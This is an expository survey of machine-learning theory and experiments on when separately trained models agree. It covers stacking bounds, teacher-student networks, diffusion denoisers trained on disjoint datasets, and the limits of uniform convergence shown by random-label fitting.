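The factor of 4 in the stacking bound is the best possible. To prove this, Eaton and colleagues let each base model output the correct answer plus noise unrelated to the other models' noise. Suppose the correct answers and the noise each have a mean square of 1. A stack of 10 such models has a loss of 1/11 and a stack of 20 has a loss of 1/21, a difference of 0.043. Two separate stacks of 10 have a mean squared disagreement of 0.165, which is 3.8 times that difference. As the noise shrinks, the ratio approaches 4. A smaller factor might still be possible for networks, since this result only covers stacking.

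For gradient boosting, which adds simple models one at a time to correct the remaining errors, the bound on D doesn't depend on the learning curve. After k rounds, D is at most 32W²/k, plus a term for imperfect choices in each round. W is the total weight that the best possible combination of simple models needs. The average of two boosted models is also a combination of simple models, so the proof doesn't need to double the model size.

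### Whether training reaches the best loss

For networks, the guarantee depends on the shortfall ε, which the theorem assumes is small. L(n) is the best loss over every arrangement of n units, so reaching it could require searching over architectures as well as weights.

No efficient method can bring a regression network close to the best loss for its size on every problem, unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that finding the weights that minimise squared error on a training set is NP-hard, even approximately and even for a single ReLU unit. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of units in networks with two hidden layers is also NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and the problems that people train networks on may be easier.

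Experiments in which the lowest possible loss is known give a better idea of typical behaviour. In a teacher-student experiment, a fixed teacher network generates the correct answers and a student network learns to reproduce them. If the student has at least as many units as the teacher, the lowest possible loss is zero, so any loss left after training is the gap between the student and the best network of its size. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, simulated training on the full input distribution, which removes any effect of limited data. They used a teacher with 17 ReLU units and trained students from 10,000 random starting points.

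Many of the 17-unit students got stuck at one of several distinct loss levels above zero. In these students, some units pointed away from the teacher units they should have matched, and the other units adjusted to compensate. Small changes then no longer reduced the loss, so training stopped. The mismatched teacher units can differ between runs, so two students at the same loss level can compute different functions. With two extra units, nearly all students ended close to zero loss. For those students, the gain from doubling is zero and ε is tiny, so the theorem guarantees that they nearly agree.

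The difficulty also depends on the teacher. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, varied the directions in which a teacher's units point. Students usually succeeded most often when the directions were very different and least often when they were similar. The success rate fell as teachers gained units and rose with the number of input dimensions. Some failed students had a unit whose switching point had moved outside the range of the data, so the unit was always on or always off. In others, every unit remained in range but training still ended at a poor solution.

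Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for practical networks, but there are signs that ordinary training does not reach it. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) compared one wide residual network on CIFAR-100 with an ensemble of sixteen thinner ones that had the same total number of weights. The ensemble reached 82.52% accuracy and the single network 80.6%. Sixteen networks side by side amount to one larger network, so a more accurate network with that many weights existed, and standard training of the single network did not find it. This evidence is indirect, because the theorem is about the loss achievable with a given number of units, and the paper compared accuracy at a given number of weights.

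### A best loss that nobody can observe

Eaton and colleagues recommend measuring the learning curve on held-out data, doubling the model size each time, and choosing a size where the curve is flat. This works well for stacking because linear regression reliably finds the best weights. For networks, the curve shows only the loss that training achieved, and L(2n), the best possible loss at size 2n, may be much lower.

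Suppose that trained networks have a loss of 0.100 at size n and 0.099 at size 2n. If these were the best possible losses for those sizes, D would be at most 0.004. But if some network of size 2n could reach 0.080, the theorem would guarantee only that D is at most 0.08, twenty times as much. A flat measured curve can mean either that larger networks can't do much better or that training failed to find the ones that do.

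Disagreement is much easier to measure than L(2n), since it takes only two networks and some unlabelled inputs. The identity implies that if disagreement is large, a network twice the size could do better. For example, if two networks each have a loss of 0.100 and D is 0.04, their average has a loss of 0.090, so L(2n) is at most 0.090.

### Losses for classifiers

Eaton and colleagues extend the theorem to predictions made up of several numbers and to any strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount μ everywhere. The factor of 4 becomes 8/μ, which is still 4 for squared error, where μ = 2.

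Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, does not meet this condition, because it becomes almost flat as a function of a network's raw scores (logits) once the network is confident. However, Wood and colleagues give an exact counterpart of the midpoint identity for cross-entropy. It combines classifiers by averaging their logits and measures disagreement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far apart two probability distributions are. Two networks placed side by side can average their logits without extra units, so the doubling argument still applies. The mean divergence of the two networks' probabilities from the combined ones is at most the gain from doubling plus the shortfall, both measured in cross-entropy.

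Neither version guarantees that the networks choose the same labels, since nearly equal outputs can fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. Agreement is easier to guarantee when a network's output is far from the cutoff. If the first network's output is at least 0.4 from the cutoff and the second gives the opposite label, their outputs differ by at least 0.4. With D at most 0.012, this can happen on no more than 0.012/0.16, or 7.5%, of inputs.

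Wood and colleagues prove that no similar identity exists for error rates, so the problem can't be solved this way. Whatever rule is used to combine the labels of several classifiers, the change in error rate depends on the correct labels as well as on how the classifiers disagree. The earlier coin-flip example, in which two optimal classifiers disagree on 40% of inputs, shows why.

### Finite data and convex classes

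The shortfall ε also refers to loss on the input distribution, whereas training reduces loss on a finite sample, so a network can fit its training examples perfectly and still have a large ε. *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Kur, Putterman and Rakhlin, 2023) deals with finite samples directly, but for a narrower kind of model. It covers least-squares fitting over a convex class, which is a set of functions that contains every weighted average of its members. Least-squares fitting picks the function in the class with the lowest squared training error.

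The variance of a least-squares fit is its expected squared distance from the average fit over all possible samples. For two independent runs, the expected value of D is exactly twice this variance. Kur and colleagues prove that the variance is at most a constant times the minimax rate, the lowest worst-case error that any method can guarantee for that class and sample size. If least squares does worse than this rate, the cause must be bias, an error the runs share, so the fits can agree closely and still be wrong, as in the stacking example.

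The proof is simplest when the inputs stay fixed and only the noise in the answers changes. The fit is then the point of a convex set closest to the observed answers, so a change in the noise moves the fit by no more than the size of that change. With Gaussian noise, this makes the distance from the fit to any fixed function nearly the same for almost every draw of the noise. The class can be covered by a limited number of small balls, at least one of which must contain the fit reasonably often. Since the distance from the fit to that ball's centre hardly varies, the fit must almost always be near the centre. Kur and colleagues show that functions with nearly the lowest training error are also close to the fit, and that this fixed-input result holds even if the true function lies outside the class. When the inputs are also random, they need further conditions on the class.

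Networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, because the average of two of them can require twice as many units. Kur and colleagues describe an older theorem, by Caponnetto and Rakhlin (2006), that does not require convexity. It shows that all functions with nearly the lowest training error become closer to each other as the sample grows, provided the class is not too complex. The theorem gives no rate for a particular sample size, and it compares only functions fitted to the same sample. If two distant functions are equally good on the full distribution, training on a fresh sample could select the other one.

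None of these theorems covers a classifier trained by gradient descent on a finite sample, such as the ResNets in the retraining experiments. To apply the doubling bound to their predicted probabilities, someone would have to prove that gradient descent brings the cross-entropy on new images close to the lowest possible for a network of that size. Even then, the bound would not determine how often the networks choose different labels for images near a decision boundary.

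## Image denoisers trained on separate halves of a dataset

Removing noise from an image is also a regression task, with a number to predict for each pixel. The best prediction under squared error is again the conditional mean, so two denoisers trained on different examples from the same distribution have the same target. Diffusion models use denoisers to generate images from random noise, so researchers can compare two denoisers by giving both the same noise and looking at the images they produce.

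### From noise to a picture

Each training example starts with a clean image x, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel gives a noisy image y. The network is trained to predict x from y. In most of the experiments below, σ ranges from 0 (no noise) to 1, which hides almost all of the image.

Many clean images could have produced the same y. The conditional mean,

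f*(y) = E[x | y],

is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given y. Suppose that an image has a single pixel, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that its noisy value is 0.8. With σ = 0.5, f* outputs 0.77, because a pixel of 0 could easily have produced 0.8 as well. With σ = 0.2, it outputs 0.999.

Gaussian noise can in principle turn any image into any other, so f* has a definite value for every possible input. Two networks that matched f* exactly would therefore compute the same function.

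An old result in statistics connects noise removal with picture generation:

f*(y) − y = σ² ∇ log p_σ(y),

where p_σ is the probability density of noisy images. The gradient on the right, known as the score, points in the direction in which noisy images become more probable fastest. A sampler starts from pure noise, moves the image a small way in the direction f(y) − y, and repeats this until almost no noise is left. In a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the denoiser together fix the picture. Other samplers also inject some fresh noise at every step.

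### Separate sets of faces

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained pairs of denoisers on face photographs from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. The two denoisers in a pair shared no training images, and the researchers removed near-duplicates beforehand. Each denoiser was trained on between 1 and 100,000 images. The denoisers were U-Nets, a standard design for turning one image into another, with 7.6 million weights. Both denoisers in a pair then generated images from the same noise.

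With 1 to 100 training images, each network produced near-copies of its own training images, so the two pictures showed different faces. With 1,000, each picture resembled a training image but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which did not resemble the images in either training set. At that size, the denoising error on new images matched the error on training images at every noise level.

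Copying is what a network would do if it minimised its training loss completely. The lowest training loss belongs to the conditional mean for the training set itself,

f(y) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²),

where the xᵢ are the training images and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. At low noise, nearly all the weight falls on the nearest training image, so a sampler that uses this function ends at one of them. Two networks that both reached this minimum on separate sets would generate different pictures, however large the sets were. The agreement at 100,000 images therefore requires something that keeps both networks away from their training minimum and leads them to a similar function instead.

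Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute this to how the network's design and training restrict what it learns. In one test, they scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way. An ideal denoiser would do just as well on these images, since it could unscramble them, remove the noise and scramble them again. The trained network did much worse on the scrambled faces than on ordinary ones.

Such a built-in preference can also make two networks share an error. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a denoiser on pictures of a disk that varied in only five ways: its position (two coordinates), its size, and the brightness of the disk and the background. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep only the five corresponding directions of change. The network also kept wavy patterns along the disk's edge and in the background. On another artificial class, images of smooth regions separated by smooth contours,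 the denoising error fell at close to the best possible rate as the noise decreased.

Nobody knows the ideal denoiser for photographs, so a shared error there could go unnoticed, however closely two networks agree.

The figure of 100,000 is specific to this set-up. Two copies of a smaller network, with 700,000 weights, generated nearly identical pictures after each was trained on a separate set of 20,000 bedroom photographs at 32 by 32 pixels. Larger images needed more data, although going from 80 to 160 pixels a side increased the requirement much less than going from 40 to 80. Even after training on 100,000 faces, the two networks generated different faces from some starting points. In one example that Kadkhodaie and colleagues traced, the paths separated about halfway through sampling.

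### Different architectures

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. The models, which included U-Nets and a transformer, differed in their training methods and samplers, but all the samplers were deterministic. For each pair of models, the researchers generated 10,000 pairs of images from shared starting noise and calculated the share that scored above 0.6 on a similarity measure designed to detect copied images. The lowest share for any pair of models was 0.7.

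Zhang and colleagues trained their models on the same images, which makes the models' agreement harder to interpret. They found high agreement in two situations. With few training images, large networks came close to the copying formula above and generated the same pictures because they had the same images to copy. Agreement returned with large training sets, where the networks generated new pictures. Kadkhodaie and colleagues ruled out copying as an explanation by training networks on separate sets of images.

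Zhang and colleagues also tested a case where the true distribution was known. They generated a training set with one trained diffusion model and trained a second model on it. Given the same starting noise, the two models produced similar pictures 80% of the time, so the second had largely learned how the first turned noise into pictures.

They found no comparable agreement in two older kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, explain that these generators turn a random vector directly into a picture. Rotating all the vectors in the same way changes which picture each vector produces but leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged. Two training runs can therefore both reproduce the distribution perfectly and still disagree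 on nearly every vector. A diffusion model instead has to learn the score, which the data distribution determines uniquely.

### How much the mean and covariance predict

A unique target does not explain how networks trained on different samples get close to it. Wang and colleagues trained a U-Net and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces from the FFHQ dataset, at 32 by 32 pixels. From the same starting noise, all four networks generated similar faces, which were closer to each other than to the nearest training images. The researchers then asked how much of this similarity a linear denoiser would predict.

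The best linear denoiser depends on only two properties of the training set, its average image μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how every pair of pixels varies together:

D(y) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ),

where I is the identity matrix. The formula is easier to read in terms of principal components, a set of uncorrelated patterns that add up to any image. If a component has variance λ across the training images, the denoiser multiplies the noisy image's deviation along it by λ/(λ + σ²). With σ² = 1, it keeps 90% of the deviation along a component with variance 9, and only 1% along a component with variance 0.01.

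When a deterministic sampler uses this denoiser and starts from very strong noise, it rescales each component of the noise, so that the component's strength in the final picture is √λ times its strength in the starting noise, measured in standard deviations. The picture therefore depends only on the average image, the covariance and the starting noise. Two random sets of 30,000 faces have almost the same average and covariance. For example, if a component's strength follows a bell curve, estimates of its variance from two such sets typically differ by about 1%.

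The linear pictures from the two sets were nearly identical. They resembled the networks' pictures but looked clearly worse at 64 by 64 pixels, especially around edges. Pictures closer to the linear prediction also tended to be more alike across the two sets, but the correlation was only 0.244, so closeness to the linear prediction accounts for about 6% of the variation in agreement from picture to picture. Shared means and covariances explain why the networks' pictures have so much in common, but they explain much less about which ones differ.

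### The variance formula, factor by factor

For linear denoisers, Wang and colleagues calculated how much the output varies between training sets of n images. They used random matrix theory, which describes how the covariance of a finite sample departs from the true one. For a noisy input y and a direction v in the output image, the variance is approximately

[ κ² / (n − df₂) ] · A(v) · A(y − μ), where A(u) = Σₖ λₖuₖ² / (λₖ + κ)².

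Here λₖ is the variance of the k-th principal component and uₖ is the part of u that lies along it.

On average, a denoiser fitted to a finite sample behaves as if the noise had a variance κ larger than its true variance σ², so it pulls weak components too far towards the average image. The exact relation is κ = σ²/(1 − df₁/n), where df₁ = Σₖ λₖ/(λₖ + κ) is roughly the number of components whose variance exceeds κ. With n = 1,000 images and df₁ = 200, κ is 1.25 times σ². df₂ is the same sum with each fraction squared.

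For large samples, the first factor, κ²/(n − df₂), is close to σ⁴/n, so using ten times as many images reduces the variance to about a tenth.

A(v) describes where in the output the denoisers disagree. Along a principal component with variance λ, it equals λ/(λ + κ)², which is largest when λ = κ. A denoiser keeps components much stronger than the noise and discards much weaker ones, so a small error in estimating their variance hardly changes the output. Near λ = κ, it keeps about half of the component, and the exact share depends more on the estimate. With κ = 1, the factor is 0.25 for a component with variance 1 but about 0.01 for variances of 100 or 0.01. Two denoisers therefore disagree mostly about the broad shape of a face at high noise and about fine detail at low noise.

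A(y − μ) describes which inputs cause disagreement. It uses the same function, λ/(λ + κ)², which declines at large λ. But a noisy image typically lies further from the average along components with large λ, where faces vary most, and this outweighs the decline. Disagreement is therefore greatest for images that depart from the average along those components.

The formula predicts the behaviour of actual linear denoisers well. With 1,000 training images and σ² = 1, its predictions for individual noisy images had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured disagreement. For deep networks, Wang and colleagues used a version of the formula for complete pictures. They trained U-Nets on two sets of 30,000 faces at 64 by 64 pixels and compared predicted and measured differences across 1,000 starting noises. The rank correlation was 0.33, and the measured differences were much larger than predicted.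 Deep networks use features of the data beyond the mean and covariance, and they evidently learn those less consistently.

Wang and colleagues tested whether agreement depends on matching means and covariances by using training sets that differed in them. They sorted faces by their second principal component and made three sets of 3,000, from the bottom, middle and top. Another set combined 1,500 faces from each extreme. Networks trained on these different sets agreed less than networks trained on two random sets, and the disagreement was especially visible between the top and bottom sets. The result held for U-Nets and transformers, and for U-Nets with 10,000 images per set.

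The linear account predicts this, but so do other accounts. The sorted sets come from different input distributions, so even perfect learners would learn different denoisers. A sharper test would use sets that have equal means and covariances and differ only in the finer structure of their images.

### What shared noise contributes

In their face experiment, Kadkhodaie and colleagues used a sampler that injects fresh noise at every step, and gave both networks the same starting noise and the same injected noise. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026) used the trained networks from that study and varied the two kinds of noise separately. They compared images using cosine similarity, which is 1 for images that match up to a scale factor and around 0 for unrelated ones.

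The average similarity was 0.91 with the same injected noise and 0.02 with different injected noise. The starting noise made little difference. With shared injected noise, similarity was 0.93 if the starting noise was also shared and 0.89 if it was not. Replacing the injected noise in the first or last fifth of the process changed the image less than replacing it in the middle.

Using the same injected noise is a fair way to compare two denoisers, because the noise is part of the sampler's input. But it makes the final pictures a less sensitive test, because shared noise can make sampling runs that began from unrelated images converge, and so may hide early differences between the networks. Emmerling and colleagues trained two more networks on separate sets of only 500 butterfly pictures, far fewer than the face experiment suggested were needed, and these also generated highly similar images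 when the injected noise was shared.

The main finding doesn't depend on injected noise, though, because the bedroom experiment and the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues all used deterministic samplers. A more direct test is to give two denoisers the same noisy image and compare their outputs, which avoids sampling.

### Divergence before the test loss reaches its minimum

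The butterfly networks trained for 50 epochs and the face networks for 1,000, which may be why the butterfly networks did not copy their small training sets. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) tracked agreement between networks during training. They trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces at 32 by 32 pixels and compared all 105 pairs, using the same starting noise and injected noise for both networks in each pair.

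The networks' pictures were most alike at around epoch 620, when many pairs were almost identical. The test loss reached its minimum at around epoch 1,333. Between those epochs, the networks kept getting better at denoising new images, but their pictures became less alike and sometimes took on features of their nearest training images. A standard test for copying flagged fewer than one picture in a thousand.

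The denoisers' outputs on identical noisy images also began to diverge well before the test loss reached its minimum. At first, two networks differed by the same amount whether the noisy image came from one network's training set or from neither. Later the amount depended on which it was, which shows that the networks had started to treat their own training images differently from other images.

Loss can fall while disagreement between runs grows, because excess risk is the sum of the error that all runs share and their variance. Suppose the shared error falls from 0.10 to 0.04 while the variance rises from 0.01 to 0.03. Excess risk then falls from 0.11 to 0.07, but the mean squared disagreement, which is twice the variance, rises from 0.02 to 0.06. Both disagreement values are within the conditional-mean bound from the previous section, which is 0.44 at first and 0.28 later.

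Garnier-Brun and colleagues studied the cause with artificial data for which they could calculate the ideal denoiser exactly. The data were strings of 16 symbols generated by four levels of rules, with higher levels linking symbols further apart. The networks learned short-range patterns first, and at this stage networks with different training sets remained similar. With 12,000 strings, the networks had too little data to learn the highest level reliably. Each network approximated that level from its own training strings, which brought it closer to the ideal denoiser but further from the other networks. With 70,000 strings, this divergence became negligible.

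Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in longer training runs on faces. The networks' images first approached the linear prediction and later moved away from it. As they moved away, networks trained on different sets agreed less. How well two denoisers agree therefore depends on when training stops as well as on the size of the training set, and test loss can reach its lowest point after agreement has peaked.

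### Noise levels and data size

In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) compared two U-Nets trained on separate sets of 100,000 CelebA faces. They gave both networks the same noisy versions of 200 images and measured the cosine similarity between the networks' corrections (output minus input). The similarity was high at σ = 1 but fell as the noise decreased. At σ = 0.001, the lowest level tested, it was 0.55, an angle of about 57 degrees.

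This would not be visible in generated pictures. The sampler Kadkhodaie and colleagues used stops at a noise level of 0.05, above the range where the corrections differ most. The denoised pictures also look alike at every noise level, because the corrections at low noise are tiny. At σ = 0.001, a denoiser that returned its input unchanged would have a squared error of only 0.000001 per pixel, compared with 1 at σ = 1.

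For the same reason, training does little to make a network accurate at low noise levels. Below about σ = 0.05, repeated denoising moved images further from the clean original. Networks trained to predict the score directly, an objective that gives low noise more weight, showed a milder loss of agreement.

Whether this disagreement matters depends on the use. Anyone who wants pictures can ignore it. It matters more for estimating how probable different images are, because the score is the correction divided by σ². Kadkhodaie and colleagues give a bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution of images and the one a diffusion model has learned:

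divergence ≤ ∫ (excess risk at noise level σ) · σ⁻³ dσ.

An excess risk at σ = 0.001 counts a billion times as much as the same excess risk at σ = 1, so denoisers with almost equal squared error can still imply noticeably different probabilities for very similar images.

Pavlova and Wei repeated the comparison with smaller training sets. With 1,000 images or fewer, the similarity of the corrections fell towards zero at noise levels of 0.01 and below. With 10,000 or more, it stayed at or above about 0.55 to 0.60, and agreement was nearly perfect at noise levels of 0.2 and above. The lowest values were about the same for 10,000 and 100,000 images, so a larger training set alone may not remove the disagreement at low noise.

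Two denoisers trained on separate sets of at least 10,000 small face images therefore learn "the same function" in the sense that their outputs agree on noisy photographs when the noise level is about 0.2 or more. At the lowest noise levels, their outputs are close in squared error, but the corrections they make are only partly the same.

To be functionally equivalent, networks would also have to agree on other inputs, and one experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that they don't. They used diffusion models to fill in missing parts of pictures, correcting the image at each step to keep it consistent with the visible part. U-Nets still agreed with other U-Nets, and transformers with other transformers, but agreement between the two types dropped markedly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the correction may push the intermediate images outside the distribution on which the networks trained.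 The correction also depends on how a network's output changes with its input, which can differ between two networks even where their outputs match.

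## Networks that can fit random labels, and uniform convergence

How closely two denoisers agree depends on details of their training, such as when it stops. Uniform convergence avoids these details by bounding the gap between training loss and risk for every function the network could compute at once, so the bound holds for whichever function training produces. This works well for small classes of functions, but large networks can fit completely random labels, and for them the bounds are too loose to be informative.

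### Counting functions

Suppose that a class contains N classifiers. The earlier argument about a list of 100 networks, which adds up the chances that each one's training error is misleading (the union bound), applies to any N. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every classifier f in it satisfies

|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ √( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

Classifiers that fit the training set perfectly have a tighter limit. As in a held-out test with no errors, a classifier with risk p gets all n examples right with a probability of at most e^(−pn). The chance that any classifier in the class with a risk above p does so is therefore at most N·e^(−pn). Setting this equal to δ gives

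R(f) ≤ ( ln N + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

A network with 1,000 weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 16,000 bits of weights, so it can compute at most N = 2^16,000 functions, and ln N is about 11,090. With 50,000 training examples, the number in CIFAR-10, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that every setting of the weights that fits all the examples has a risk of at most 22%. By the triangle inequality, two such settings disagree on at most 44% of fresh inputs.

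A direct argument about pairs gives the same figure without using the correct labels. If two functions disagree on a share p of inputs, the chance that they agree on all n training inputs is at most e^(−pn). There are fewer than N² pairs, so with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every pair that agrees on all n training inputs satisfies

disagreement rate ≤ ( 2 ln N + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

This limit is again 44% for the small network. The direct version has an advantage when labels are noisy. In the coin-flip task, adding two risks could never give a limit below 40%, but the direct limit keeps shrinking as n grows, as long as the two functions agree on the training inputs.

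With 50,000 examples, a network could have at most about 44 weights for the limit on disagreement to be as low as 2%. For a network with 11 million weights, roughly the size of an 18-layer ResNet, the limit on risk is 2,440, where 1 means every answer is wrong. Lowering this limit to 5% would take about 2.4 billion training images.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting weight settings overstates the size of a class, because many settings compute the same function. Counting also fails if the weights can be any real numbers, because N is then infinite. But on n particular inputs, even an infinite class of two-label classifiers produces at most 2ⁿ different labellings, and often far fewer.

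The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs, d, that its functions can label in all 2^d possible ways. For straight lines in the plane, it is 3. Lines can separate the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot produce every labelling of the four corners of the square in the earlier example. When n is larger than d, the class can label n inputs in at most (en/d)^d ways. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, that is about 10^24 labellings out of a possible 10^301.

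In the form that Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, use, training error is within ε of risk for the whole class, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, once

n ≥ C·( d + ln(1/δ) ) / ε²,

where C is a fixed constant. The number of examples therefore has to be well above the VC dimension. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that a finite VC dimension is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee of this kind on every distribution. They also give an example in which the number of weights is misleading: the curves sin(αx) have a single adjustable weight, α, and an infinite VC dimension.

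VC bounds also apply to disagreement between classifiers. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that a class keeps its VC dimension when each function in it is replaced by one that marks where the original differs from a fixed classifier g. If g is a second network trained on separate data, and the VC dimension d is small enough, the share of the first network's training inputs on which the two networks differ is within ε of their true disagreement rate, whatever the correct labels are.

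Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit coin flips on the actual training inputs. With classifiers that output +1 or −1, and coin flips σᵢ that are also +1 or −1, it is

Rad = E[ max over f of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

A class with a single function scores 0. If the best function for each set of coin flips matches 60% of them on average, the class scores 0.2, and if some function always matches all of them, it scores 1. With Rad averaged over training sets, every function in the class satisfies

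R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + Rad + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A class that can fit any labels has Rad = 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether ordinary image networks can fit any labels. They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one and trained standard networks without changing the training settings. The table gives their results for networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random alterations to the images.

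| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels. The networks also fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a full-size Inception network fit 95.20% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

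Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs with d numbers each. The network uses d weights to project the inputs to different positions on a line. Each of its n hidden units switches on just before one of these positions. We can then set the output weights in order along the line, choosing each to give the next input its label without changing the outputs for earlier inputs. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, this takes about 103,000 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has.

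The experiment shows why bounds based on the size of the class are vacuous here. The small Inception network had zero training error and about 90% test error on random labels. Any B that covers every function this network can compute must therefore be at least about 90 percentage points, unless the training set was a rare exception. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not depend on the labels, so B is the same for the network trained on true labels. That network's measured test error was 14.25%, but the theory guarantees only that it is at most about 90%, which is no better than guessing.

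The theorems still hold. The 90-point gap on random labels is well below the limit, which is in the thousands, and the gap for the network trained on true labels is also far below it. Sterkenburg and colleagues state that the theorem gives a useful guarantee for a small class, and that these networks do not form one. This does not imply that a network from a large class must generalise badly.

The same capacity means that the function class alone can't limit how much two networks disagree. If a network can fit arbitrary labels on 50,000 images, two settings of its weights can both label the first 40,000 correctly and disagree on all of the other 10,000. Retrained ResNets agree far more than this, so their agreement must depend partly on which settings training reaches.

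Techniques meant to prevent overfitting do not shrink the class enough either. Inception still fit the random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay, and it reached about 90% training accuracy on random ImageNet labels with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. AlexNet with weight decay, however, did not fit random labels.

### Counting only the functions that training reaches

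Functions that fit random labels might be irrelevant, because training on real data does not produce them. Many later bounds therefore cover a smaller class, such as networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested some of these bounds on five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, with one example per update. Test error fell with the number of training examples m roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, using ten times as many examples cuts test error by about 63% but increases the bounds at least 4.8-fold. The bounds scaled better with m when each update used more examples.

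When two networks were trained from the same starting point on separate samples, the distance between their weights also grew with the sample size m, even as both networks became more accurate.

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a task in which uniform convergence fails even for the smallest relevant class, the functions that training produces on typical datasets. Each input has two parts. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise is a Gaussian vector with D dimensions and an average squared length of 32. A linear classifier's weights start at zero, and training adds y times the input to them once for each example.

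Suppose m is 1,000 and D is 1,024,000. We can calculate y times the classifier's output, which is positive when the answer is right.

- On a fresh input, the signal contributes exactly 4. The new noise is almost perpendicular to the noise stored in the weights and contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier errs only if this is below −4, which happens about 0.003% of the time.
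- On a training input, the noise also meets its own copy in the weights, which contributes 32, so the total is about 36.
- On a training input whose noise has been multiplied by −1, the copy contributes −32. The total is about −28, and the answer is wrong.

The classifier is therefore almost perfect on fresh inputs and wrong on every noise-reversed training input. Uniform convergence fails for the following reason.

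1. Reversing the noise in a dataset S gives another dataset, S′. Since the noise is symmetric, S′ is exactly as likely as S.
2. A uniform convergence theorem can exclude a share δ of datasets as unlucky. If δ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all datasets, neither S nor S′ is excluded.
3. The theorem must limit |R − R̂| for every function trained on a remaining dataset, with R̂ measured on any other remaining dataset. This includes the classifier trained on S and tested on S′.
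4. That classifier has a risk of 0.003% and an error of 100% on S′, so the limit must be nearly 100 percentage points.

The bound is vacuous even though the true difference between training error and risk is negligible. Choosing a narrower class cannot avoid this, because the class already contains only functions that training produces, and all of them can have tiny risk.

The example also shows that two classifiers can agree on almost all fresh inputs without being the same function. The classifiers trained on S and S′ have the same signal weights and opposite noise weights. They disagree on only about 0.006% of fresh inputs, but on all 2,000 inputs in the two training sets. Small average error can hide large local errors in more ordinary problems too. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses "uniform" in another sense, to refer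 to error at the worst input. It proves that when inputs have many dimensions, the average error of least-squares ReLU networks can shrink at the best possible rate while their worst-case error shrinks much more slowly.

Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The two classes were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell steadily as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. When they projected each training point onto the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of these new points, even though they had the same distribution as fresh data. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale, with tiny distortions around the training examples.

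### Replies to the construction

Negrea and colleagues answered that uniform convergence can still do part of the work if we apply it to a surrogate, a simpler model that behaves much like the trained one. For a trained model f and a surrogate g,

R(f) − R̂(f) = [R(f) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R̂(f)].

Uniform convergence over the class of surrogates bounds the middle term. The first and last terms measure how far the surrogate's risk and training error are from those of the trained model. Bounding them needs a separate argument. The surrogate is used only in the proof, so nobody has to train it.

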